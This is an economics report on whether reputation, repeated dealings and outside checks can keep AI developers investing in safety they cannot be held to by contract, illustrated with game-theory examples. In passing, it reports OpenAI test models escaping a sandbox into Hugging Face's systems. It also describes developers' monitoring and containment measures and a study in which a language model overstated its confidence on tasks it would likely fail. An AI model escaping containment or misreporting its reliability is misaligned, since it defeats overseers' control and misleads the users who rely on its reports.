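# Can Reputation and Repeated Dealings Keep AI Developers Investing in Safety?

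## What is safety investment, and why can a contract not specify it?

An AI developer is a company that trains large AI models and sells access to them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the largest. Their models answer questions, write software and increasingly work as agents that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. These systems can do harm when a user misuses them or when they do something nobody wanted. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills got out of their closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts code and AI models, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (2026).

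*Safety investment* means the money, computing power and staff time that a developer spends, and the delay it accepts, to lower the chance that its AI causes harm. Most of it happens inside the company. Customers and governments can read what a developer publishes about it but can seldom check whether it is accurate, so a promise to spend more on safety is hard to enforce in court. Economists have studied how suppliers, franchise owners and employers keep similar promises for fear of losing future business. It is still an open question how far the same fear can make AI developers keep theirs.

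### What the spending buys, and how much of it shows

Safeguards are the part of safety investment that outsiders can see best. The developer limits the product itself by training the model to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a weapon, or by putting a filter in front of it. Anyone with an account can try to get around these limits, and many people do. But that only tests the models on sale. Developers also run unreleased models on their own computers, where no customer can probe them.

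Before release, a developer's staff, and sometimes invited outsiders, test the model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. The developer usually publishes a report with scores. Readers learn which tests the company chose to describe, but they have to guess how many hours the testers spent and how hard they tried to make the model fail.

Alignment research is the work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend and stay responsive to human oversight. Developers publish some of this research, but an outsider cannot tell from a published paper whether the company uses the method on its best models, or how many of its researchers do this kind of work.

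Security means preventing theft and, increasingly, containing the models themselves. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what the company changed after the Hugging Face breach, including stronger isolation for programs that models write and tighter limits on which systems can reach the internet. Outsiders had little chance to judge the earlier barriers before a model got through them.

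Monitoring means that the developer watches what its models do while they work. At OpenAI, detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass suspicious cases to slower, costlier automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, the company expects its staff to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. Anthropic runs one system that blocks dangerous actions before an agent takes them. It stopped about one action in 47,000 during August 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese technology site's account of figures that Anthropic had released. A second system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which roughly the 50 most urgent go to human reviewers. These numbers are unusually concrete, but an outsider cannot use them to work out how often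 an alarm should have gone off and did not.

Outsiders also can't tell how long a company has delayed a model for safety, because they see when it comes out but not when it would have come out if the company had cared less. OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026 and put its largest planned training run on hold. The public knows this because OpenAI announced it, and a company with an ordinary engineering delay could announce much the same thing.

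The common problem is that most of the evidence about a developer's conduct comes from the developer itself. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani 2026), an Associated Press article, reports that details about AI risk have come primarily from the companies. It describes an exception in which, at Anthropic's invitation, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, interviewed the company's staff and analysed internal data that the company supplied over about 11 weeks.

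### Seeing is not proving

Economists call an act *observable* if the other party can see it, and *verifiable* if the other party can also prove it to a court. In *Past and Future Developments in the Economics of Relational Contracts* (2023), Fahn, MacLeod and Muehlheusser give the example of a manager who catches a security guard asleep. If no third party can confirm what happened, the firm cannot write an enforceable contract that makes the guard's pay depend on it. Malcomson explains in *Relational Incentive Contracts* (2010) that the parties likewise cannot write an enforceable contract tying payment to a supplier's quality if nobody can verify that quality.

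Suppose a hospital pays to use an AI model, and the contract requires the developer to test it thoroughly for dangerous medical advice. The developer hands over a forty-page safety report. The hospital's engineers read it, use the model for a month and conclude that the testers asked easy questions. They may well be right, but the developer did run tests and deliver a report, so in court, experts on each side would argue about whether the questions were hard enough. The hospital can switch to another developer, but it would struggle to win damages. Its position is still fairly good, because its engineers could at least form an opinion of the tests. Much safety work is a *hidden action*, a choice that outsiders cannot see and must infer from results.

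A contract could instead specify something countable. Computing power, or compute, is the best candidate. Anthropic has called it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research and development, in a statement quoted by Wheatley in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026). In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log every job its chips run and the hours used, so that auditors can check how much compute goes into making models more capable. They consider the basic version too weak to verify a slowdown, since companies would have strong reasons to game it. With further measures, they think auditors could hold the error to about 6%, but someone would still have to decide which jobs count as capabilities research.

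Even with a perfect log, a contract that uses testing hours as a proxy for care would not guarantee the hospital the care it wants. A developer required to spend a million chip-hours on safety testing could spend them on easy tests.

### Why nobody can write down "adequate care"

Even if courts could see everything, the parties would still have to say in advance what the developer must do, and they cannot do that for risks nobody has met yet. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that a new model built for very long tasks, during limited use by staff, failed in ways that the company's existing pre-release tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring that covers the whole task, and then restored access for limited use. A contract written that spring requiring the model to pass every existing test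 would have missed these failures.

The standard changed again within weeks. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model in development, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its own risk framework, and it extended monitoring to all work in which Astra used software tools. Naming a particular test in a contract does not help for long either. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), tests that their designers expected to stay hard for years now become uninformative within months because models score near the top.

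Lawyers have long dealt with terms they cannot specify by writing "reasonable care" and letting a judge decide later what it means. This works tolerably well in trades with a long record of accidents and settled customs to compare against. In frontier AI, the customs are a few years old at most, and the companies whose conduct would be in dispute are the ones setting them. Legislators have so far made more modest demands. Several American states now require developers to describe their safety practices publicly, which does not by itself settle how good those practices must be. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes these requirements and argues that transparency alone is no longer sufficient.

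### How business people manage without the contract

None of this is unique to AI. For *Non-Contractual Relations in Business*, the law professor Stewart Macaulay (1963) interviewed 68 business people and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms about how they used contract law. Nearly all the companies had plants in Wisconsin. He found that they often made little use of it. Buyers sent orders with their own terms printed on the back, sellers replied on forms with different terms, and clerks filed both. Ten of the 12 purchasing agents he asked said that this happened frequently. One large packaging manufacturer checked its orders for a few days in each of four years. It had failed to agree terms, or to form a binding contract at all, on 75% of the orders it checked in 1953 and 59.5% in 1956, the best of the four years. This was a real risk because the firm printed each customer's design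 on the packaging and could not resell it.

Businesses handled disputes the same way. One purchasing agent told Macaulay, "One doesn't run to lawyers if he wants to stay in business." All ten of the agents he asked about cancellation expected to be able to cancel an order if they paid the seller's main expenses, regardless of any legal right the seller had to lost profit.

People stayed honest mostly because sellers wanted repeat business. Some buyers graded their suppliers and sent the report cards to the suppliers' top management. Purchasing agents gossiped about bad suppliers at trade meetings. Salesmen and buyers had often known each other for years, and a salesman who had to face an angry customer put pressure on his own factory.

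Economists call this kind of arrangement a *relational contract*, an informal agreement that the parties keep because they would lose valuable future dealings by breaking it. Fahn and colleagues trace the term to writing on law and economics and count Macaulay's study among the early evidence. The agreement is *self-enforcing* if each party prefers to keep it even though no outsider enforces it. This requires the future business to be worth more than the gain from *reneging*, or breaking the promise for an immediate profit.

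Macaulay warned that his sample might well be biased and called his findings tentative, but they have held up reasonably well. Bozovic and Hadfield (2012) ran 30 new interviews and found much the same habits in stable, traditional industries, though habits differed in industries with high rates of innovation. Macaulay later wrote, in reply to a critic, that many studies of manufacturers and their suppliers largely supported him. His remarks appear in Indisputably's *Stone Soup Mini-Course*.

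Macaulay's explanation is harder to apply to AI than his findings are. He thought business people could do without contracts partly because most manufactured goods can be tested on arrival, which leaves little room for honest disagreement about quality. He also pointed out that a broken promise was seldom a disaster, since a buyer could insure against it or split an order between two suppliers. Neither condition holds for AI safety. The buyer cannot test for it on delivery, and the worst failures could harm people who never bought anything. When the stakes were high and the deal unusual, Macaulay's business people did turn to lawyers, as in the sale of the Empire State Building, which took more than 100 attorneys and a 400-page contract. The stakes in AI safety would justify a contract that long, but the buyer could put few terms in it that a court could enforce.

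### Whose good opinion a developer needs

An AI developer has a reputation at stake in four relationships, including those with its customers and its staff. Customers can stop buying, though they judge the developer mainly by the product they use. Staff see far more of the safety work than outsiders do, and they can resign or speak out.

This report treats governments and investors as one relationship because both let a developer operate largely on the basis of what it says about itself. Chan and Huamani reported that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves. In November 2026, Anthropic was preparing a public share sale that could be the largest ever.

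The last relationship is with rivals. A developer that holds back loses less if the others do too, so each has an interest in what the others promise. When OpenAI paused training in August 2026, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, Constantin reported. A month later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. The Statesman's *Anthropic reveals 80% of its code is now written by Claude* reports that the company had already argued that a pause by one developer alone would mainly let another take the lead.

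### Two numbers that do not compare

Safety investment is widely debated, but there is little data on it. Two figures from late summer 2026 are among the most specific that any developer has published, and each company produced its own figure.

Anthropic published its figure on 17 September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post meant to show the public what happens inside such companies. About 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026 went to safety research. Within the part of that work which relied on AI to do the research, the share was about 12%. According to IT之家, Anthropic regards the 6% as conservative because it leaves out work that improves both safety and capability, as well as the compute that runs safety classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous use. The figures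 also cover only one week. Safety research tends to need less compute than training a frontier model, so a small share of compute need not mean a small share of effort.

A month earlier, OpenAI had publicly put the overhead of its new monitoring at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". Inference means running a model, as opposed to training it. The monitoring was compulsory for tool-using training runs and tests of models at or above a certain level of capability, and for all tool-using work by Astra. The company added that the overhead varied substantially by kind of work. Constantin reported that OpenAI does not intend to bill customers for the monitoring.

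The two figures measure different things, so they do not show that OpenAI spends three times as much on safety as Anthropic. Anthropic's figure is a share of all its research and development compute, while OpenAI's is the extra compute that monitoring adds, as a share of the work it covers. Suppose a developer has 100 units of research compute. A 20% overhead comes to 2 units if 10 units go to monitored work, and 10 units if 50 do. OpenAI has not said which case is closer to its own. The companies also counted different activities. Anthropic counted research and left out its safety classifiers, which are probably the closest thing it has to the monitoring of running models that OpenAI counted. IT之家 reports that Anthropic regards its measurements as prototypes and says that comparison between developers still lacks common methods and independent checks.

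Converting either percentage into dollars is no easier. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You put the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, but the 6% applies only to the research and development part of that total. OpenAI said that its new security work after the Hugging Face breach came at "great cost" but gave no figure. Outside experts told Fortune (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026) that the compute used to investigate the breach had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, excluding the engineers' time and the weeks of lost training.

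## When does a promise that no court enforces get kept?

Published figures on safety spending are too rough to test a theory, so this example uses an imaginary developer that has promised its customers to spend 10 a year on safety. The unit can be any amount of money, since only the proportions matter. At the end of each year, the customers see exactly what the developer did. Real customers see far less, and a developer that can hide its spending has more reason to cheat, so this example shows the most that reputation could achieve.

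While its customers trust it, the developer earns 20 a year more, after paying for safety, than it would without their trust. This extra profit is the *trust rent*, R, and the 10 it spends on safety each year is the *cost of safety*, c. The trust rent can be much smaller than the company's profit. A developer with the best model on the market might make 100 a year and still make 80 after everyone learned that it had stopped testing, because customers wanted the model anyway. Only the 20 it would lose gives it a reason to keep testing.

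### Ten now against twenty a year

Customers pay during the year and find out only at the end whether the developer did the safety work. A developer that skips the work therefore collects the usual 20 plus the 10 it did not spend. Customers then stop trusting it, and it loses the trust rent for good. A developer that keeps its word earns 20 this year, 20 next year and so on.

Comparing the two means putting future money into today's terms. The *discount factor*, δ, is what one unit of profit next year is worth today, a number between 0 and 1. It falls with impatience and with the chance that the relationship ends for some unrelated reason. Keeping the promise forever is worth

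R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ)

and breaking it now is worth R + c. The developer gets this year's R either way, so subtract it from both. The promise is worth keeping if

c ≤ δR/(1 − δ).

The left side is the gain from cheating, and the right side is today's value of all the trust rent from next year on. With the example's numbers, the developer keeps its promise if 10 is at most 20δ/(1 − δ), which requires a δ of at least 1/3. At a δ of 0.9, the future rent is worth 180, 18 times what the developer would save by cheating. At 0.2 it is worth only 5, so the developer cheats. The same condition applies every year, because the developer always has the same 10 to gain and the same future rent to lose.

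A threshold of one third is easy to meet. If interest is the only reason to discount the future, a δ of 1/3 corresponds to an interest rate of 200% a year, while a rate of 10% gives a δ of about 0.91. Ordinary interest rates are therefore unlikely to explain why a promise on these terms is broken.

More ambitious promises are harder to keep. Suppose the developer promises to spend 20 a year on safety instead of 10, and customers pay no more for it. The gain from reneging doubles, and the trust rent falls from 20 to 10 because the developer spends the other 10 on safety. The lowest δ at which the developer keeps its promise rises from 1/3 to 2/3. The developer earns 30 a year from being trusted, before safety costs, and can credibly promise to spend at most 30δ a year.

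### Where the rent comes from

In a textbook competitive market R would be zero, because competition pushes the price down to cost. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) analyzes how this affects quality, assuming that no court enforces anything and that customers share information perfectly, so a firm that cheats one buyer loses all of them. Every firm would still cheat at the competitive price, because an honest firm only covers its costs and a cheat therefore has no future profit to lose. Customers expect this, so they won't pay for more than the minimum quality they can check before buying.

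A firm has reason to keep its promises when its price is far enough above its costs that losing customers would hurt. Klein and Leffler compare this premium to "protection money" that consumers pay to get what the firm promised. The premium must be larger when the promised quality is higher, when interest rates are higher, and when buyers could miss a drop in quality on inspection. Buyers of AI can check very little about safety before they buy, so by this reasoning they would have to pay a large premium. But a smaller premium is enough for a firm with growing demand, because it stands to lose more sales than it has today, and demand for AI has been growing very fast.

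A premium attracts new firms, but customers who understand the situation take a lower price as a sign that the seller means to cheat. In Klein and Leffler's account, the entrants therefore compete by spending on things that lose their value if customers leave, such as advertising, an expensive sign or a carpet cut to fit one shop. This spending uses up the profit but preserves the reason to be honest, because it works like collateral that the firm loses if it cheats and customers leave. Specialised production equipment can also serve as collateral. An AI developer's chips are probably poor collateral, since it could rent them to another company after its own customers had gone. The money it has spent on making its name known would be harder to recover.

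Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, explains the same premium as compensation for the cost of building a reputation. A new firm has to make good products from the start but can charge only the price of bad ones until customers learn that its products are good, so it loses money at first. The later premium is the return on that loss. If any firm can enter the market, the premium settles at the interest rate multiplied by what the firm would save by cutting quality, and the firm makes no more than a normal return over its lifetime. The algebra is in an earlier version, Shapiro (1980), *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*.

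For the imaginary developer, this premium would be very small. It saves 10 by reneging, so at 10% interest free entry would leave it a trust rent of 1 a year. That is just enough to offset the gain from reneging, since 1 a year forever is worth 10 today, but a slightly higher safety bill or a slightly lower price would make reneging profitable. The 20 in the example therefore assumes that something besides the need to build a reputation keeps rivals out, such as a lead in technology or a shortage of chips. How far a real developer's promises can be relied on depends heavily on how much of its trust rent would survive open competition.

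Neither argument works if everybody knows when the business will end. Klein and Leffler point out that a firm has nothing to lose by cheating in its last year, so it cheats, and customers who know this will not pay extra that year. That leaves the firm no future premium to protect in the year before, so it cheats then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. If customers know that the firm will close some day but not when, a premium can still keep it honest.

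### Whose trust, and whose temptation

In the cases so far, only the seller has made a promise, and every buyer has learned whether the seller kept it. In *The Existence of Self-Enforcing Implicit Contracts*, Bull (1987) found that informal agreements between an employer and its workers depend on reputation inside the firm rather than in the wider labour market. Workers retire, which brings back the problem of the last year. In *Implicit Contracts, Incentive Compatibility, and Involuntary Unemployment*, MacLeod and Malcomson (1989) note that the employer can still have reason to keep its promises if each generation of workers tells the next enough about how the employer treated them.

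Whether a promise is kept also depends on how many people react when it is broken. Levin (2002) contrasts a firm that would lose the trust of its whole workforce by cheating one worker with a firm that makes a separate bargain with each. The difference is large for AI safety because customers share a model, so the developer cannot skip the tests for one customer and run them for the rest. Suppose a developer has ten customers of equal size and saves 10 by skipping the tests. If all ten find out and leave, it loses 20 a year. If only one does, it loses 2 a year, and the lowest δ at which it still runs the tests rises from 1/3 to 5/6.

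MacLeod and Malcomson's main contribution was a model in which both sides can make promises. A worker or supplier does work that no court could measure, and the buyer may pay a bonus after seeing it. Either side could cheat, the worker or supplier by doing poor work and the buyer by withholding the bonus. In a retrospective with the same title, MacLeod and Malcomson (2023) show in the simplest form of the result that the promises can be kept only if the two sides' combined future gain from staying together, in today's money, is at least the cost of doing the work, however they split that gain.

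This can help a developer that earns little from being trusted. Suppose that customers gain 15 a year by dealing with this developer instead of the next best choice. Adding the developer's 20 makes 35, which lowers the lowest δ to 2/9. If customers then bargain the price down by 15, the developer's trust rent is only 5 and theirs is 30. With only its own rent to lose, the developer would need a δ of 2/3. But the customers now have so much to lose that they can credibly promise a bonus for good safety work, and with the right bonus 2/9 is enough again. However, a developer has many customers, and each would like the others to pay the bonus. Macaulay's purchasing agents could reward a supplier they knew personally. A chatbot subscriber can't realistically pay extra at the end of the year for careful testing, so the developer's own rent is the safer figure to use.

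Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2001), in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm*, asked how ownership changes the temptation to break a promise. Suppose a part is worth 100 to a manufacturer and 60 to anyone else. With no promise between them, the manufacturer and an independent supplier would split the difference and trade at 80. If the manufacturer promises 90 for good work and then breaks the promise, it still has to buy the part at 80, so it saves only 10. If the supplier is an employee, the manufacturer already owns the part and saves the whole 90 by refusing to pay. But an independent supplier can also gain by breaking the promise, because unlike an employee it owns the part. If outsiders would suddenly pay 90, the split-the-difference price rises to 95, and the supplier does better by refusing to sell at the promised 90.

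Baker and colleagues argue that a promise is kept only if the largest temptations to break it, added across both sides, don't exceed the value of the relationship over the best alternative. Anything that improves a party's alternative after a breach therefore weakens the promise, and laws can change that alternative as well as prices can. Their argument also bears on who should test a model. Suppose a developer promises to delay a release if its testers find something serious. If the testers are employees, the developer owns their report and can withhold it. Outside evaluators with the right to publish have some recourse, so the developer gains less by ignoring them. The drawback that Baker and colleagues identify also applies here, because evaluators who can publish have a reason to write what will impress outsiders, whether or not it helps to fix the model.

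Jonathan Levin's *Relational Incentive Contracts* (2003) added luck to the analysis: a careful supplier can have a bad year, and a careless one can get good results. Levin showed that the best agreement can often keep the same terms every year, without worsening them after a bad year or improving them after a run of good ones. If the parties care only about expected money and can pay each other freely, they can replace any reward or penalty delivered through next year's terms with a payment now. When the buyer sees only the result and not the effort, MacLeod and Malcomson's retrospective explains, a single bonus for results above a threshold is enough.

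The example can therefore use the same c and R every year without losing much. It does assume that the business stays much the same from year to year, which is a strong assumption for frontier AI.

### The outcome in which nobody trusts

Even when c is well below δR/(1 − δ), the developer may not invest in safety. The condition shows that a promise *can* survive if customers expect the developer to keep it. If they expect it to cheat, they pay no premium. The developer would then get nothing back for spending 10 on safety, so it doesn't spend it, and the customers' expectation proves correct. *Module 10*, a set of teaching notes by Georgiadis, makes the general point that whatever the parties would do if they met only once remains an equilibrium (a situation in which nobody gains by changing course alone) when they meet repeatedly. This is true however patient they are, so the outcome without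 trust is as stable at a δ of 0.99 as at 0.1.

In MacLeod and Malcomson's 1989 model of the labour market, firms and workers who would both gain from an agreement may never make one, because neither trusts the other to honour it.

Economists have studied this problem in the laboratory, mostly with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating in any one round but both do better if neither cheats. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from many such experiments. People cooperated more when cooperation could be an equilibrium, but that alone did not guarantee it. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's experiment in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, when cooperation could not be an equilibrium, it fell to low levels as players gained experience. If companies behave at all like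 these players, whether cooperation can be an equilibrium is a better guide to which promises will fail than to which will last.

There is some evidence that a public recommendation can set expectations. In their retrospective, MacLeod and Malcomson describe experiments by Brandts and MacLeod in which players were advised how to play. In simple games, players followed the advice if it described a stable equilibrium, even when another equilibrium would have made everyone better off. In complicated multi-stage games, many departed from it. Customers might similarly learn from a published safety commitment what to expect and when to be angry. It is debatable whether a forty-page safety framework is more like the simple games or the complicated ones.

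*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models this problem for AI. Developers build safe or unsafe systems. Some users always adopt the system, some never do, and others check what the developer did and stop using the system if it was unsafe. One kind of user checks every round until they have seen enough good behaviour, then checks only occasionally. Checking costs money, and successful strategies spread as others copy them. The model settles into one of three states: users stay away from unsafe systems, nearly everyone uses unsafe systems, or nearly everyone uses safe ones.

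The first state is the outcome without trust. The second arises because users can trust too much. If every developer is safe, users who never check do better than users who do, because they avoid the effort of checking. But once nobody checks, a developer that drops its safety work loses no customers. Bashir and colleagues find that the good state requires penalties for unsafe behaviour that exceed the extra cost of safety, and checking that is easy enough for users to do at least occasionally. This result comes from a model rather than from observing real users, but it exposes a weakness in the imaginary developer's bargain, which assumed that customers would keep checking every year and that checking would take no effort.

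### When customers would rather forgive

The condition relies on the threat that customers will leave for good if they find out that the developer skipped its safety work. But by then the damage is done, and leaving means giving up a product they like. If the developer apologises and offers to start again on the old terms, both sides would be better off if the customers accepted. A developer that expects to be forgiven has no reason to do the safety work in the first place. MacLeod and Malcomson recognised this problem in 1989. They write in their retrospective that they missed a good solution, which Eric van Damme published in 1989 and Levin later applied to relational contracts.

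The customers could solve this by continuing to buy but demanding a lower price after a breach. If δ is 0.9, a cut of a little over 11 for the following year is enough, because discounted to the year of the breach it costs the developer slightly more than the 10 it saved. The developer resumes the safety work and the customers keep buying, so no value is lost. Renegotiating couldn't benefit both sides, because anything the developer recovered would come from the customers. If the developer cheats again, the price cut starts again. The largest cut it would accept rather than continue without its customers' trust costs it as much as losing the trust rent permanently, so the limit is still c ≤ δR/(1 − δ).

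This works neatly only if the two sides can transfer money to each other without loss. MacLeod and Malcomson note that when one side dislikes risk, there may be no agreement that survives renegotiation. Theorists have also not settled on what should count as surviving. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) reports broad agreement on a weak version of the test but not on how to strengthen it, and one well-known stronger version can rule out every equilibrium. *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts* (Watson, 2021) reviews a different approach that models the bargaining explicitly, so the threats the parties can make depend partly on their bargaining power.

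Many AI customers have little bargaining power. A government department with a large contract could insist on a price cut after a breach, but a person who pays by the month can only stay or cancel. If most monthly subscribers would stay, the developer risks far less than 20 a year by breaking its promise.

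## What if nobody can see whether the safety work was done?

So far, the imaginary developer's customers have learned at the end of each year exactly what it did. Suppose they now learn only whether its AI caused a serious accident. The chance of an accident is 1% a year if the developer spends the promised 10 on safety and 3% if it doesn't. Customers leave for good after an accident, whatever caused it, because they have no other way to tell a careful developer from a careless one.

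Call the two chances p and q. A developer that always does the work earns the trust rent, R, this year and will be in the same position next year unless it has an accident. If V is what that position is worth, then

V = R + δ(1 − p)V, which gives V = R/(1 − δ(1 − p)).

Skipping the work for a year saves c, the cost of safety, and raises the chance of losing all the later rent by q − p. Call that difference D. The promise is worth keeping if the saving is no more than the expected loss:

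c ≤ δDR/(1 − δ(1 − p)).

With c at 10 and R at 20, the developer now keeps its promise only if δ is at least 0.971, compared with 1/3 when customers could see the work. At a δ of 0.9, the trust rent from next year on is worth about 165. Skipping the work raises the chance of losing that rent by only 2 percentage points, which costs the developer 3.3 on average. It cheats because skipping the work saves 10.

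The condition is easier to judge as an interest rate. If the developer discounts the future at a yearly rate r, so that δ = 1/(1 + r), it keeps its promise only if r is at most DR/c − p, which is 3% here, compared with 200% when customers saw everything. Investors in a young and risky industry usually want a yearly return much higher than 3%, so on these numbers the fear of losing customers after an accident is not enough to make the developer keep its promise.

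### How little a clean record shows

A careful developer has a 90% chance of going ten years without an accident, and a careless one has a 74% chance. A customer who initially thinks a developer is equally likely to be careful or careless will therefore raise the chance that it is careful from 50% to only 55% after ten years without an accident. An accident is much stronger evidence and would cut that initial estimate from 50% to 25%. But even a careless developer has an accident only once every 33 years on average, so customers seldom get that evidence.

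If accidents are ten times rarer, at 0.1% a year with the safety work and 0.3% without it, skipping the work still triples the risk. But the right side of the condition falls from 3.3 to less than 0.4, and the highest interest rate at which the developer keeps its promise falls to 0.3%. Reputation therefore works worst against the rarest harms, and much of the worry about advanced AI is about harms that have never happened. These figures also assume that customers hear about every accident and know whose model caused it. If they can trace only half of the accidents to the developer, the deterrent is about half as strong.

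### Adding an outside check

Suppose that an outside evaluator also examines the developer every year. If the developer skipped the work, the evaluator exposes it with probability a, the *detection probability*, and customers leave. The evaluator never accuses a developer that did the work. A developer that cheats now loses its customers if it has an accident, which has probability q, or if it has none but the evaluator catches it, which has probability a(1 − q). So

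D = (q − p) + a(1 − q).

At a δ of 0.9, a detection probability of about 4.2% is enough to restore the promise. An evaluator that weak would miss the cheating in roughly 23 years out of 24. It still works because the developer has so much to lose. Each extra percentage point of risk costs it about 1.65, so a few points outweigh the 10 it would save by cheating.

The baseline from here on is a δ of 0.9 and a detection probability of 10%. The right side of the condition is then 19.3, compared with a cost of 10. The check accounts for 16 of the 19.3, and the fear of accidents accounts for the other 3.3.

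| What customers learn | Extra chance of losing them by cheating (D) | Most the developer would spend on safety at δ = 0.9 | Highest interest rate at which it spends 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exactly what the developer did | 100% | 180 | 200% |
| Accidents only | 2% | 3.3 | 3% |
| Accidents, plus a 4.2% check | 6.1% | 10 | 11% |
| Accidents, plus a 10% check (baseline) | 11.7% | 19.3 | 22% |

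The table holds the trust rent at 20. At the baseline, the rent could fall to about 10.4 before the developer started to cheat.

The 10% figure is an illustration, not an estimate for any real company. The example also assumes that the developer cannot refuse the check, but METR needed an invitation to examine Anthropic.

False alarms greatly weaken the incentive to do the safety work. If the evaluator also wrongly accuses a careful developer in 5% of years, the right side falls from 19.3 to 7.9 and the promise fails. Doing the work then gives less protection against an accusation, and keeping customers is worth less because even a careful developer can expect to lose them within about 17 years. With a detection probability of 10%, the promise holds only if the false-alarm rate is no higher than about 3.8%.

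### Punishing a developer that did nothing wrong

Even without false alarms, customers sometimes have to punish a careful developer. Green and Porter's *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984) analyzes the same problem in a cartel. The members agree to limit output to keep the price high, but they can't see how much the others sell. They see only the market price, which falls when somebody cheats and also when demand is weak. If the price falls low enough, they start a price war, then go back to cooperating after a fixed time. In equilibrium nobody cheats, so the members know that weak demand caused the low price. They fight the price war anyway, because each member would have a reason to cheat if low prices went unpunished.

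Customers of the imaginary developer are in the same position. At the baseline they can work out that it has done its safety work, so when an accident happens they know it was bad luck. They still have to leave, or the developer would have less reason to do the work in future. These departures lower the value of the careful developer's trust rent from 200 to about 183.

At the baseline, customers don't need to leave forever, because a boycott of seven years is the shortest that keeps the developer honest. Without the outside check, even a permanent boycott is too weak, so customers have no room to shorten it. They will be more tempted to forgive than when they could see the cheating, because they now have good reason to think that the developer is innocent.

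### Trust as a belief about the company

Customers in these examples know what the developer cares about and use the threat of leaving to keep it investing in safety. In everyday speech, "reputation" more often means what people believe about a company they are unsure of.

Holmström (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, gave the standard account for managers. Employers pay a manager according to how able they think the manager is, and they judge this from results that also depend on effort and luck. Managers therefore work hard to look more able than they are. Employers expect this effort and allow for it, so they aren't fooled, but a manager who slacked would look less able than the others. After many years, one more result hardly changes employers' opinion of a manager, so the incentive fades unless the manager's ability keeps changing. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to “Managerial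 Incentive Problems”*, corrected some mathematical errors and found that the results remain qualitatively the same.

Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, proved a more general result, that a reputation of this kind eventually disappears. In the example, customers think there is some chance that the developer would do the safety work regardless of profit. A developer that cares only about profit can gain by imitating one that would. But if it did the work every year, customers would expect the same conduct from both kinds of developer, so an accident would not change their opinion of which kind they were dealing with. The profit-minded developer would then have no reason to do the work. It must therefore skip the work at least some of the time, and customers gradually learn from its record which kind it is.

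This happens however patient the company is. Once customers know what kind of company it is, it will keep up only the conduct that they could have enforced by threats alone. So a developer that customers believe to be principled might keep a promise for some years even though the condition above fails, but not indefinitely. Cripps and colleagues suggest that a reputation lasts only if something keeps renewing customers' doubts about what kind of company they face. A new owner or chief executive could do that.

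*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) applies the same logic to an AI agent with a reputation. In its model, a user hears how confident the agent is about a task and then decides whether to hand it over. If the user believed every report, she would blame any failure on bad luck and the agent could exaggerate without hurting its reputation, so honest reporting cannot be an equilibrium. When Arghal and colleagues put a language model in the agent's role and told it its true chance of success, it claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks that it would probably fail. The experiment concerns a model's reports about its own work, which is very different from a company's safety budget, but one of the theoretical results applies more easily to developers. An agent with a secure enough reputation exaggerates no matter how patient it is, because the user will excuse a failure.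 A developer that customers trusted that much could have an accident and keep them, so it would have less reason to be careful than the baseline implies.

### Good news and bad news

In *Reputation for Quality*, Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn (2013) model a company with no fixed character, so customers are unsure instead about the quality of its product. That quality depends on what the company invested in the past, and it lasts until a change in technology makes it obsolete. Much safety work lasts in the same way. A good containment system protects next year's tests as well as this year's, until a stronger model can get through it.

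Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn's 2010 working paper shows that a company's incentive to invest depends on the kind of news that reaches customers. In the simplest good-news case, the news is an event that only a high-quality product can produce, such as a successful drug trial. Such news helps a company most when customers think little of it, so companies invest to build a reputation and slacken once they have one. In the simplest bad-news case, the news is an event that only a low-quality product can cause, such as an exploding battery. This hurts a company most when customers think highly of it, so the companies with the best reputations invest the most. A company that has lost its reputation has nothing left to protect, so it stops investing, and customers who expect this stay away. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn call this position a "shirk-hole".

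Accidents and failed checks are both bad news, so this is a real danger for the imaginary developer. It is careful only to keep its customers' trust, so it has no reason to be careful once that trust is gone. That would matter less if losing their trust put it out of business. But a company with the best model could keep most of its profit, and it would then be running that model without doing any safety work.

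Levine (2021), in *The Reputation Trap*, finds a similar trap in which someone with a bad reputation may sensibly decide not to invest in a better one because others are too unlikely to notice, even though the same person would work to keep a good one. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn cite evidence from eBay, where Cabral and Hortaçsu found that sellers who receive negative feedback become more likely to receive more of it and to leave the site. This fits the theory, but the pattern might also arise because sellers who already plan to leave stop trying.

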